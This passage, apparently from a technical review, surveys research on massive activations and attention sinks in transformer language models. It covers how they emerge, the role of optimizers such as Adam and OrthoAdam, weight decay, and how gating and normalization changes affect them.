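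The evidence for this alignment is weaker than the evidence for the amplifier. It comes partly from a t-SNE plot of one sink head and one ordinary head, and t-SNE distorts distances when it draws high-dimensional vectors on a plane. The clamping test described earlier supports the link in Llama-3-8B, because removing the massive channels almost eliminated the sink. Li also found that in GPT-2, the largest jump in the first token's values comes two layers before the largest jump in attention to that token. The gap is one layer in Pythia, and in Llama both jumps occur at the same layer.

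The spike's earlier onset doesn't prove that it causes the sink, and in GPT-2 and Pythia, clamping the spike did not remove the sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to a learned query bias, the first feed-forward block's transformation of the position encoding, and structure in the key projection. Disrupting any of these weakens, removes or relocates the sink. The route through RMSNorm therefore explains sinks in some architectures but not all, and models retrained with other normalization can have sinks without massive activations.

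### Super weights and massive weights

Other papers trace massive activations to smaller parts of the network. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing a single parameter can raise a model's perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. Apple's post about the paper, *The “Super Weight”*, gives an example in which Llama-7B completes a text sensibly with this parameter and writes gibberish without it.

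These super weights are abnormally large entries $D_{ki}$ of the down-projection. Setting one to zero removes unit $i$'s contribution to channel $k$, and with it most of that channel's spike. The test is thus close to zeroing a massive activation, and the same objection applies. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) tested whether one can adapt a model by training only its super weights, and concluded that this fails. That is unsurprising if they mainly set the size of a constant.

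In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) looked at the units before the down-projection. They fed models the beginning-of-sequence marker and found the five units with the largest values in the layer where massive activations first appear. They call the corresponding rows of the gate and up projections massive weights. In Llama-3-8B, these rows contain about 0.0005% of the parameters. In one test they set these rows to zero, and in another they set all the remaining rows of the same two matrices to zero. The table gives average perplexity on three text collections and average accuracy on five tasks.

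| Model | Layer | Perplexity, intact | Without the five units | With only the five units | Accuracy, intact | Without the five units | With only the five units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2 of 32 | 8.2 | 122.7 | 21.0 | 73.0% | 39.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 4 of 80 | 5.4 | 7,707 | 6.9 | 80.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 of 126 | 3.6 | 1,135 | 5.8 | 81.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% |

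Removing nearly all the units in one early feed-forward block makes the model only moderately worse, perhaps because dozens of other layers remain, as long as the units that produce the spike are kept. Oh and colleagues go further than these results support when they infer that pretraining concentrates on the massive weights.

### The emergence layer and the gating channel

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the layer where the spike appears the Massive Emergence Layer. Its main example is layer 7 of Qwen3-4B. At this layer, the first token's values are concentrated in channels where the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block has large scales, so the RMSNorm enlarges that token far more than others. Removing this RMSNorm made the massive activation much smaller but did not eliminate it.

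When they removed the feed-forward block instead, large values still emerged in the middle layers and then faded with depth. This does not fit well with the claim that a single layer generates them. Sun and colleagues also list two step-up blocks for Qwen2.5-7B. Shi and colleagues observed a sink in the attention block of layer 7, which comes before the feed-forward block that produces the spike. They suggest that the first token's hidden state already has a stable direction by then.

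*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the spike to one channel of the block's input, which is channel 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In one sequence of five random tokens, this channel's value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the others. The first token's other channels were all below 2 in magnitude.

To test the block without text, they drew random inputs from a heavy-tailed distribution and swapped the largest value into a chosen channel. The output had massive activations when the chosen channel was 894, but not when it was 0 or 1742. Heavier-tailed inputs, which have larger maxima, raised the largest output from about 40 to 400.

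Their derivation lets the gating channel's value $x$ grow while the other channels stay fixed. For large positive $x$, the output approaches

$$y \approx x^2 \sum_j \alpha_j\,\omega_j$$

where $\omega_j$ is column $j$ of the down-projection scaled to length one. The coefficient $\alpha_j$ is the product of unit $j$'s gate weight for the channel, its up weight for the channel and the original length of the column. It is zero if the gate weight is not positive. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a single column holds 99.98% of the squared coefficients, and this column has the shape of the massive activations. In the five other models they studied, two or three similar columns share the role.

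### Where the accounts agree and conflict

Most of these findings describe different steps of one mechanism. RMSNorm scales enlarge certain channels, including the gating channel. The massive weights then multiply two projections of the result, and the super weights carry the product into the spike channels. The papers mostly agree on the layer where this happens, which the table lists, counting from one.

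| Model | Sun and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Mao and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 and 5 | 4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 7 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, built on it | – | 5 | 5 | – |
| Llama 3 and 3.1, 8B versions | – | 6 and 7 | 2 | 2 |

The last row shows a real discrepancy. Mao and colleagues find that the spike begins at layer 2 in a DeepSeek model built on Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Shi and colleagues give layer 6 for Llama-3.1-8B itself and layer 7 for its instruction-tuned version. The papers may define the start of the spike differently.

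Mao and colleagues also dispute replacing $\operatorname{SiLU}(x)$ with $x$. They compared the gate vector before and after SiLU at the first token. An exact match would give a cosine similarity and a length ratio of 1. LLaMA2-7B came close, with 0.97 and 0.81, but QwQ-32B had 0.30 and 0.12, and Qwen2.5-1.5B had 0.23 and 0.16. Mao and colleagues accept the approximation for only one of six models, LLaMA2-7B.

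Despite this objection, the growth is still quadratic. A unit with a strongly negative gate value contributes almost nothing, but the output of a unit with a strongly positive one is still the product of two nearly linear functions. The sum in $U_k$ must therefore include only the units that are switched on, as in the formula for $\alpha_j$. Computing $U_k$ over *all* units could be misleading for the Qwen models, because the spike token switches many of them off.

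The remaining question is whether the trigger is a single channel or a direction across many. Mao and colleagues ran ten sentences through LLaMA-3.2-1B and overwrote the first token's value in channel 894 just before the step-up block. They then measured the sink score, the average share of attention that the first token receives, in the next layer. It was 0.89 at the usual value of 8.8, stayed near 0.89 down to −2.5, and fell to about 0.46 at −7.5 and below. (Some of the remaining 0.46 need not be a sink. In a ten-token sentence, attention spread evenly over the available tokens would give the first token 0.29.)

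So the sink keeps its full strength even when channel 894 has a value typical of other tokens. The first token's other channels must also matter, which fits a trigger direction better than a single gate. If they contribute $b_g$ to the dominant unit's gate and $b_u$ to its up projection, the unit computes

$$\operatorname{SiLU}(w_g x + b_g)\,(w_u x + b_u)$$

With large enough $b_g$ and $b_u$, the product stays large at $x = 0$, and the gate closes only when $x$ is strongly negative. The spike may also shrink over part of this range without affecting the sink, since RMSNorm removes most differences in size.

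### What the weights leave open

One can find the amplifier without running the model on any text, by computing $U_k$ for every channel from the three matrices and looking for exceptional values. This search shows how strongly the block would respond to an input along the trigger direction, but not which tokens produce such an input.

Which token becomes the attention sink can depend on how the training sequences began. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) finds that models trained with a beginning-of-sequence marker always in first position lose their sink when the marker is missing, while models trained without the marker form a slightly weaker sink at whatever token comes first. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that sink patterns also change considerably when the input repeats the same token.

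With the same weights, Mistral-7B can produce massive activations at different tokens, depending on whether and where the input contains the beginning-of-sequence marker. When Oh and colleagues ran the model on a text without the marker, the massive activations appeared at the first period rather than the first token. When they put the marker at the start, the massive activations appeared at the marker instead of the period. When they inserted it after the period, both tokens had massive activations.

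## Training experiments on the optimizer

Training produces the weights that cause massive activations, but the architecture does not require extreme values to be concentrated in individual channels. A large feature in a random direction would spread thinly over all the channels. Trained models instead have a few channels with very large values, so something in the training procedure must favour channels over other directions. To find it, researchers trained models from scratch and changed one part of the procedure at a time.

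### Rotating the residual stream during training

Elhage and colleagues used a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 channels exceeded 6 in magnitude at least once in a test batch of 128 sequences.

They began with LayerNorm, whose mean subtraction and per-channel scales both depend on the choice of axes. They replaced it with a form of RMSNorm that has one learned scale for the whole vector, so it works the same way in any rotated basis. The new model predicted text as well as the original, and its activations had, if anything, heavier tails.

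Another possible cause was floating-point rounding. Adding values of very different sizes loses precision, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate channels. Elhage and colleagues tested this by rotating all the matrices of the trained model. The loss was about 3.02 before the rotation, and the rotation changed it by far less than training with a different random seed does.

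Rounding could still affect the gradients during training, so they also trained two models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every block applies the same rotation when it reads from the residual stream and reverses it when it writes. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write uses its own rotation. Both models reached practically the same loss as the ordinary model.

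| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis at the feed-forward input, after the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Far above 3 | No rotation |
| Shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | About as high as in the ordinary model |
| Independent rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly raised, mostly in early layers |

When the blocks shared a rotation, the outliers moved to the coordinates in which the blocks store their weights. The outliers nearly disappeared with independent rotations, which left the blocks with no coordinates in common. A single block can therefore have only a small effect, and large outliers form only when many blocks write to the same channels.

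Elhage and colleagues concluded that the most likely cause of outlier dimensions was Adam, the optimizer that turns gradients into weight changes, because it treats each weight separately. They did not claim to have proved this, since all their models used the same optimizer.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), multiplies the gradient $g$ by a learning rate $\eta$ and subtracts the result from the weights. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient:

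$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2, \qquad \Delta\theta_t = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The squaring, square root and division are done separately for each weight.

The direction of Adam's step depends on the axes used to describe the weights. Suppose a model has two weights and its first gradient is $(3, 1)$. Each weight's average gradient is then as large as the root of its average squared gradient, so Adam moves both weights by $\eta$, in the direction $(1, 1)$. In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient is $(2.83, -1.41)$ and Adam's step is $(1, -1)$ times $\eta$, which is $(1.41, 0)$ times $\eta$ in the original axes. SGD would step along $(3, 1)$ in both cases.

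Adam's division by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ also means that a weak gradient can build a large weight. If a weight's gradient is 0.001 at every step, the ratio $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$ is 1 and the weight moves by the full learning rate $\eta$. If the gradient averages 0.001 but fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ratio is about 0.01. Adam therefore amplifies small gradients that keep the same sign. It does this separately for each weight, and each weight belongs to a particular channel.

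### Training without Adam's axes

In a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, Adam raised the excess kurtosis to over 100, while SGD with momentum (which averages the gradients but not their squares) kept it near 0. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

Kaul and colleagues compared more optimizers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. All models in the table use a single-scale RMSNorm and softmax-1, a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing. The SGD models trained for eight times as many steps as the others.

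| Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432 |
| RMSProp (no average of the gradient) | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302 |
| SGD with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 | 18 |
| SGD without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 | 44 |

RMSProp, like Adam, scales gradients using a running average of their squares, and it also produces outliers. Models trained with SGD don't develop them, but they also learn far more slowly, so comparing SGD with Adam doesn't isolate the effect of Adam's dependence on the coordinate axes.

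Kaul and colleagues designed OrthoAdam to change only the coordinate axes in which Adam computes its step. For each parameter matrix, they draw a random orthogonal matrix $Q$ before training and keep it fixed. At each step, OrthoAdam rotates the gradient $g$ to $Qg$, computes Adam's averages and step $\bar s$ in the rotated coordinates, and applies $Q^{\top}\bar s$ to the weights. It trains about as fast as Adam, but activation kurtosis falls from 140 to 3.

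That result depends on the normalization. With one learned scale per channel, OrthoAdam gave a kurtosis of 381, higher than the 230 that Adam gave with the same normalization. These scales can be folded into the next matrix after training, but during training they are separate per-channel parameters. They probably bring back the bias toward individual channels that OrthoAdam removes from the matrices. Outliers can also form without learned scales, as Elhage and colleagues found.

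He et al. tested SOAP, which also runs Adam in rotated coordinates but keeps updating the rotation based on past gradients. In a standard 125-million-parameter model with ordinary LayerNorm, switching from AdamW (Adam with separate weight decay) to SOAP lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1, and perplexity improved from 15.40 to 14.80. They compute kurtosis over channel norms, so the 5.1 isn't comparable with the values near 3 above. They also trained an image classifier on which SGD and Adam learn at similar speeds. SGD still produced smaller outliers than Adam, so slow learning can't be the whole reason for its low kurtosis.

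Adam's constant $\epsilon$ allows a more gradual test, because raising it makes Adam behave more like SGD with momentum. When $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{\hat v}$, the step is close to $-\eta\,\hat m/\epsilon$, which is proportional to the average gradient. Raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ lowered the kurtosis of the 125-million-parameter model from 61.4 to 43.6. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the average kurtosis over layers exceeded 600 with the small $\epsilon$. With the large $\epsilon$, the peak kurtosis stayed below 10, but the model learned much more slowly.

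He and colleagues also found smaller outliers at lower learning rates. Sun and colleagues' results in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* only partly agree. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, and the largest activation was 1,447 at the lowest learning rate, 3,818 at four times that rate, but only 2,723 at sixteen times. The lowest rate also gave the worst perplexity, 11.8 against 10.1 for the standard setting, so its smaller activations may be partly due to the model having learned less.

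### Muon, from scratch and in fine-tuning

Muon is a newer optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) gives its update as

$$M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + G_t, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\operatorname{NS}(M_t)$$

where $G_t$ is the gradient matrix. The function NS rescales $M_t$ so that all its singular values are close to 1. If $M = U\Sigma V^{\top}$ is the singular value decomposition, the step is roughly $UV^{\top}$. Rotating the residual stream turns $M$ into $RM$ for a matrix that writes to the stream, and the step into $RUV^{\top}$, which is the old step rotated in the same way. So for these matrices, Muon has no preferred axes. Training runs usually still use Adam for embeddings and biases, however, and the embeddings go straight into the residual stream.

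Park and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment than those of Kaul and He. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training*, cited by McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, they replaced Adam with an optimizer chosen to avoid a privileged basis. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, and it did not develop the usual activation outliers. This makes it hard to dismiss the earlier results as a quirk of small models or short training.

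In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned SigLIP-2, an image model that its developers had pretrained with AdamW. The activations still had large outliers after fine-tuning, whether with Muon or AdamW.

This is consistent with the result for training from scratch. An optimizer without preferred axes won't create alignment with particular channels, but it also has no tendency to remove alignment that is already in the weights. Chavan and colleagues also traced the outliers to such weights. In one feed-forward layer of SigLIP-2, the three largest singular components of the weight matrix supplied 99% of the largest activation, compared with 14% in the older SigLIP and 19% in CLIP. The outliers in their comparison of optimizers are also inside the feed-forward block, before its down-projection. The nonlinear function there acts on each unit separately, so a rotation would change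 what the block computes, and extreme values in single units are less surprising than in the residual stream.

Fine-tuning a language model with Muon instead of Adam can have a small effect on activation kurtosis. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) reports lower kurtosis with Muon on four benchmarks and slightly higher on another.

### How massive activations appear, grow and concentrate

McClendon and colleagues tracked individual channels through training. They trained a 51-million-parameter model with 512 channels, saving it every 500 steps, and also studied the published Pythia checkpoints. Small models rarely meet the usual thresholds for massive activations, so they tracked the sink token's largest channel, whatever its size.

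The channel that becomes largest differs between training runs, even with the same architecture and data. It was channel 207 under one random seed and 263 under another. Three training runs of Pythia-410M had no channel in common among their top three. If the architecture or the text determined which channels become largest, the same ones should recur. The fixed channels of each released model are therefore due to chance in its training run.

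The largest channels become fixed early in training. In the main run of Pythia-410M, the three channels that end up largest are already the top three from about step 4,000 of 143,000. In the 51-million-parameter model, the largest channel changed from 221 to 308 and then to 207, and it stayed 207 from about step 5,000.

Channel magnitudes rise and then fall during training. At one layer of the small model, all 98 sizeable channels grew and later shrank, as did 382 of 398 at another. The ratio of the largest value to the median can keep rising after the largest value starts to fall. At layer 5, the largest value peaked near step 20,000, but the ratio climbed steadily to about 400 because the median was falling faster.

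Meanwhile, the sink token's squared length becomes concentrated in fewer channels. In Pythia-410M, the top three channels' share of it grew from 55% to 99% between steps 16,000 and 143,000. At step 16,000, these channels could still substitute for one another. Removing any one of them lowered average attention to the sink by at most 0.015, but removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

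To find out what keeps the large channels large, McClendon and colleagues looked at the weights that write to them. Weight decay pulls every weight toward zero by a fixed fraction at each step, so AdamW's update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\tilde g + \lambda w)$$

where $\tilde g$ is the gradient after Adam's division and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. For small steps, the squared length of $w$ changes at the rate

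$$\frac{d}{dt}\|w\|^2 \approx 2\eta\,\|w\|^2\,(\tilde G - \lambda), \qquad \tilde G = -\frac{\langle w, \tilde g\rangle}{\|w\|^2}$$

The weights grow while $\tilde G$, the relative push from the gradient, exceeds $\lambda$. In Pythia-410M, $\lambda$ is 0.01. Computed from the raw gradient, the push on the large channels was only about 0.0001, far too weak to resist the decay. After Adam's division it was above 0.01 for the large channels and near zero for random ones. This is the amplification of small but persistent gradients described above, observed in a trained model. (McClendon and colleagues estimated the division from 200 batches of other text, not from the optimizer's own records.)

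The push was similar for both groups, so it doesn't explain why three channels survive and others collapse. McClendon and colleagues do not resolve the question.

### What weight decay changes

McClendon and colleagues also took the 51-million-parameter model near its peak and continued training with and without weight decay, on the same batches in the same order. The median activation magnitude kept rising without decay, but with decay it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate also declined. The massive activation was noisier, and at a constant learning rate it levelled off instead of falling.

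McClendon and colleagues then varied the weight decay $\lambda$ between 0.05 and 0.4. Stronger decay made the massive activation peak earlier and lower, with a height roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling the decay about halves the peak. With no decay, the activation did not peak before the run ended. The square root follows from the growth condition if the gradient's total push on the weights is proportional to $1/m$, where $m$ is the activation's magnitude. The relative push is then proportional to $1/m^2$, and setting it equal to $\lambda$ gives the rule. But they inferred the $1/m$ relationship from the measured peaks, so the rule summarizes those measurements and does not predict them.

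Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in 7-billion-parameter models. The largest activation was 3,818 with a weight decay of 0.1 and 12,275 without decay. Without decay, perplexity was also slightly worse, at 10.4 instead of 10.1, and attention sinks were less common.

In both results, weight decay limits how large the values become. The square-root rule can't predict the 12,275, because it gives an infinite peak when $\lambda$ is zero, while the actual value is still finite when training stops. By the same rule, cutting the decay from 0.1 to about 0.01 would raise the peak from 3,818 to 12,275, so an increase of this size is at least plausible, although the rule comes from a model less than a hundredth as large.

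Studies agree less about what happens after the peak. When Sun and colleagues trained on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, the largest activation was 1,848 instead of 3,818, which is consistent with massive activations eventually shrinking. But Chen and colleagues' survey found that the peak activation in Ling-mini was still growing between 5 and 20 trillion tokens.

In the small model at $\lambda = 0.1$, the massive activation fell even though the norm of the weights that write to its channel rose from 10.8 to 11.5. The activation can therefore fall without weight decay shrinking those weights. McClendon and colleagues could not establish why this happened.

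### Alignment with channels and the need for a large value

The optimizer experiments mostly explain why extreme values line up with individual channels. A model might still need a token whose hidden state has a very large norm, in any direction. RMSNorm shrinks the rest of a token's vector by the same amount whether a large constant lies along one channel or along a random direction. If LLaMA2-7B's largest massive activation, 2,622, were spread evenly over 4,096 channels with the same norm, it would add only about 41 to each. The near-Gaussian kurtosis in the rotated models of Elhage and colleagues therefore doesn't show whether those models had lost such a constant or spread it across channels.

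Kaul and colleagues' main experiment changes the optimizer and the softmax independently, which helps to separate the two questions. Each model has 130 million parameters, and the figures are averages over layers.

| Model | Change | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Largest value, first token | Largest value, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 514.9 | 141.5 | 7,018 | 1,015 |
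| GPT-2 | softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 | 1,134 | 968 |
| GPT-2 | OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 | 4,285 | 433 |
| GPT-2 | Both | 10.1 | 7.3 | 318 | 262 |
| Llama 2 | None | 435.0 | 170.0 | 4,623 | 1,627 |
| Llama 2 | softmax-1 | 208.2 | 181.2 | 1,340 | 1,230 |
| Llama 2 | OrthoAdam | 435.8 | 169.5 | 4,686 | 1,629 |
| Llama 2 | Both | 4.2 | 6.9 | 161 | 157 |

In GPT-2, OrthoAdam removes most of the outlier dimensions that affect every token but leaves an activation above 4,000 at the first token. Softmax-1 reduces the first token's activations to roughly the level of the other tokens' but does not affect the outlier dimensions. The massive activation at the first token therefore seems to depend on the attention mechanism, and the outlier dimensions seem to depend on the optimizer.

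Llama 2 doesn't fit this division. OrthoAdam alone had no effect there, even on later tokens, but adding OrthoAdam to softmax-1 removed nearly all the outliers. Kaul and colleagues say that outlier activations are unrelated to first-token attention, which is too strong a claim for this model.

The first token in GPT-2 is also evidence against the view that Adam alone causes the alignment. With OrthoAdam and ordinary softmax, its kurtosis was still 446 out of a possible 766, so its large values were concentrated in a few channels. Neither OrthoAdam nor the single-scale normalization favours particular channels. Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, got kurtosis near 3 with rotations, without changing the softmax. Kaul and colleagues' models must therefore have some further source of alignment, which neither paper identifies.

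One proposed reason for a large value concerns the gradients. Every later token that attends to the sink sends a gradient back to it, and these gradients add up. Passing backwards through RMSNorm divides them by the size of the sink's hidden state:

$$\|g_x\| \le \frac{\|\gamma\|_\infty\,\|g_y\|}{\operatorname{RMS}(x)}$$

Here $g_y$ is the gradient at the output of RMSNorm, $g_x$ is the gradient that reaches the hidden state $x$, and $\|\gamma\|_\infty$ is the largest learned scale. A large hidden state therefore limits the gradient that reaches the sink token. McClendon and colleagues checked this in their small model by removing its largest channels one at a time. The product of $\|g_x\|$ and $\operatorname{RMS}(x)$ stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, including when they removed the massive channel, which changed the token's root mean square by only about 5%.

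They also enlarged the sink token in two ways, either doubling the weights that write to the massive channel or scaling up the 16 largest channels together. Both changes had the same effect on the root mean square. After 300 more training steps, 73% of the excess had disappeared in the first case and 71% in the second. Training seems to regulate the length of the whole vector, not the value in one channel. Both tests come from a model in which several channels have similar magnitudes, so the results may not carry over to fully trained models, where a few channels account for almost all of the vector's magnitude. The tests also show that size affects gradients, but not that massive activations grow because of this effect.

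## Training experiments on attention and normalization

A large hidden state limits the gradients that reach a sink token, but this doesn't explain why a model develops a sink. The usual explanation is that standard attention gives a head no direct way to output nothing, so the model learns to use sinks and massive activations instead. If this is right, a model whose architecture lets heads output nothing directly should not develop sinks or massive activations, and should predict text just as well.

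### How a sink lets a head contribute almost nothing

Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so an attention head that outputs zero makes no change to the token's representation. This is often the right result, for example when a head looks for earlier mentions of a name and there are none. But a head's output is an average of value vectors with weights that sum to one, so the head can't output zero by giving every token zero weight. Lowering all the attention scores by the same amount doesn't change the weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

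A token with a very short value vector solves the problem. If it receives 99% of the attention, everything else in the text contributes only 1%. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, prove that a small output can require such a sink. Suppose the sink's value vector has length at most $c_0$, and every other value vector has a component of at least $c_1$ along some shared direction. If the sink receives weight $p$, the output's component along that direction is at least $(1-p)c_1 - p\,c_0$. For the output's length to be at most $\delta$, with $\delta < c_1$, the weight must satisfy

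$$p \ge \frac{c_1-\delta}{c_0+c_1}$$

With $c_1 = 1$ and $c_0 = \delta = 0.05$, the sink must receive at least 90% of the attention.

The shared direction matters because the other value vectors would mostly cancel if they pointed in random directions. A head could then output almost nothing by spreading its attention evenly, since the average of 1,000 random vectors of length 1 has a length of about 0.03.

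Concentrating attention on one token, the sink, also requires a large gap in scores. If $n$ other tokens have equal scores, the sink's score must exceed theirs by $\ln\left(n(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon\right)$ to leave them a combined share $\epsilon$ of the attention. For 1,000 other tokens, the gap is 11.5 for a share of 1% and 13.8 for 0.1%. No finite gap brings the share to zero. Massive activations can help produce the gap, because RMSNorm turns a spike token into a nearly constant vector that queries can reliably match.

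In practice, a sink's contribution isn't exactly zero. Sun et al. (2024) split the attention output in LLaMA2-7B into the part from the spike tokens and the part from all other tokens. The part from the spike tokens was nearly identical at every position and similar across inputs, so the sink acts roughly like a constant bias.

### Supplying the null output directly

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort argued in *Quantizable Transformers: Removing Outliers by Helping Attention Heads Do Nothing* (2023) that attention heads should be able to produce a null output. According to Luo and colleagues' summary of the paper, softmax can induce outliers when heads try to approximate a partial or null update. The paper proposed two remedies, a clipped softmax and a gate on the attention output. According to Vemula, both shrank the outliers enough to allow low-bit quantization.

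Sun and colleagues instead gave each head an extra key $k'$ and value $v'$, which are learned parameters and don't depend on the text. The head's output becomes

$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{s\le t} e^{z_{ts}}\,v_s + e^{z'_t}\,v'}{\sum_{s\le t} e^{z_{ts}} + e^{z'_t}}, \qquad z'_t = \frac{q_t\cdot k'}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $z_{ts}$ is the ordinary score between tokens $t$ and $s$. If $k'$ and $v'$ are both zero, this is softmax-1, which just adds 1 to the denominator. A head can then output almost nothing by making all its scores strongly negative.

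Sun and colleagues trained three GPT-2 models: a standard one, one with a special sink token at the start of every text, and one with extra keys and values in attention. All three performed equally well at convergence, but only the third had no massive activations. Its largest activations grew gradually with depth instead. The sink token gave other tokens something to attend to, but each layer still had to compute that token's key from its hidden state. The third model stored the extra keys as parameters, so it didn't need a hidden state to produce them. The experiment used only a small GPT-2, and the researchers left training stability to later work.

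OpenAI's GPT-OSS models have a learned sink of this kind. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found neither attention sinks nor massive activations on the real tokens of GPT-OSS, though outlier dimensions remained. This is consistent with the GPT-2 models of Kaul and colleagues, in which softmax-1 shrank the first token's extremes but not the outlier dimensions. The finding is harder to reconcile with the peak of 43,008 that Chen and colleagues measured in gpt-oss-20b. That value may belong to an outlier dimension, or to a kind of token that Qiu and colleagues' inputs lacked.

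### Gated attention

A gate multiplies a head's output by a factor computed from the token's current hidden state:

$$\tilde o_t = g(h_t)\odot o_t$$

When the factor is close to zero, the head contributes almost nothing, regardless of where it attends. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied such gates in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, and later papers credit the gates with reducing sinks and massive activations. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next includes a gate on attention. In the 2026 comparison, its largest residual activation was 38.5, whereas Qwen3-235B, which has no such gate, had activations above 1,000 in two channels of the first token.

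In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues compared several gates in Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters. They report training on 100 billion tokens, but their configuration lists 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, which is 10 billion. They measured sinks by the sink ratio, the share of heads in which some position in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the attention on average. Attention spread evenly over the available tokens would give the first position about 7%, well below the threshold. The peak is the largest activation.

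| Gate | What it depends on | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| One per channel | Current hidden state | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| One per head | Current hidden state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One for all heads | Current hidden state | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| One per head | Nothing (fixed) | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Not specified | Position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
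| Not specified | Token embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Only gates that depend on the current hidden state removed most of the extremes. A fixed gate can weaken a head permanently, but it can't switch the head off for one token and on for the next. A gate shared by all heads can't switch off one head while leaving the others active, and many sinks remained when it was used. These results closely fit the null-output explanation, because the effective gates can switch off individual heads for particular tokens, which is the role sinks have in that explanation.

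### Changing the normalization

If models use massive activations to build sinks, preventing the massive activations might remove the sinks. Sun and colleagues tested this by changing the normalization of the same 7-billion-parameter model, without adding a gate.

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each block (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
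| Sandwich normalization, query-key variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Sandwich normalization adds a second RMSNorm at the end of each block, before the block's output enters the residual stream. If its learned scales are 1 and the model has 4,096 channels, this RMSNorm limits what a block can add to any one channel to 64, so a single block can't add thousands. Reaching 520 would take at least nine blocks adding to the same channel.

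The query-key variant keeps the normalization of the block outputs but normalizes only the queries and keys on the input side. The trained model has almost no large values, which Sun and colleagues take as confirmation that massive activations mainly serve to influence queries and keys. But the change also exposes the other parts of the network to the unnormalized stream, where a value in the thousands could do a lot of damage, and this may be why so few large values developed.

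DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that treats each channel separately:

$$\operatorname{DyT}(x)_j = \gamma_j\tanh(\alpha x_j)+\beta_j$$

A huge value in one channel no longer shrinks the others, so it can't turn a token's input into a sparse constant. Even so, this model has the highest sink ratio in the table. Its heads still concentrate attention on the first token, through a mechanism that Sun and colleagues did not identify.

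Sinks can thus exist without massive activations. The same study found very large activations with few sinks. In one model, the training loss included only predictions from position 1,024 onwards. Perplexity stayed at 10.1, but the sink ratio fell to 13.0% and the peak activation rose tenfold, to 38,470. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with predictions from nearby text, by letting heads ignore distant tokens. However, they measured the sink ratio on 64-token texts, and this model had never trained to predict tokens at those positions, so longer texts would provide a fairer test.

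Sinks also depend on the size of each head. Reducing the head dimension from 128 to 8, while keeping 32 heads, lowered the sink ratio from 46.0% to 4.1% and the peak from 3,818 to 291. It also raised perplexity to 11.3, partly because the model had less total attention capacity. With that capacity held fixed, 512 heads of size 8 had a sink ratio of 11.0% and a peak of 1,205. Sun and colleagues attribute the effect to larger heads having more room to separate the sink's key from ordinary keys.

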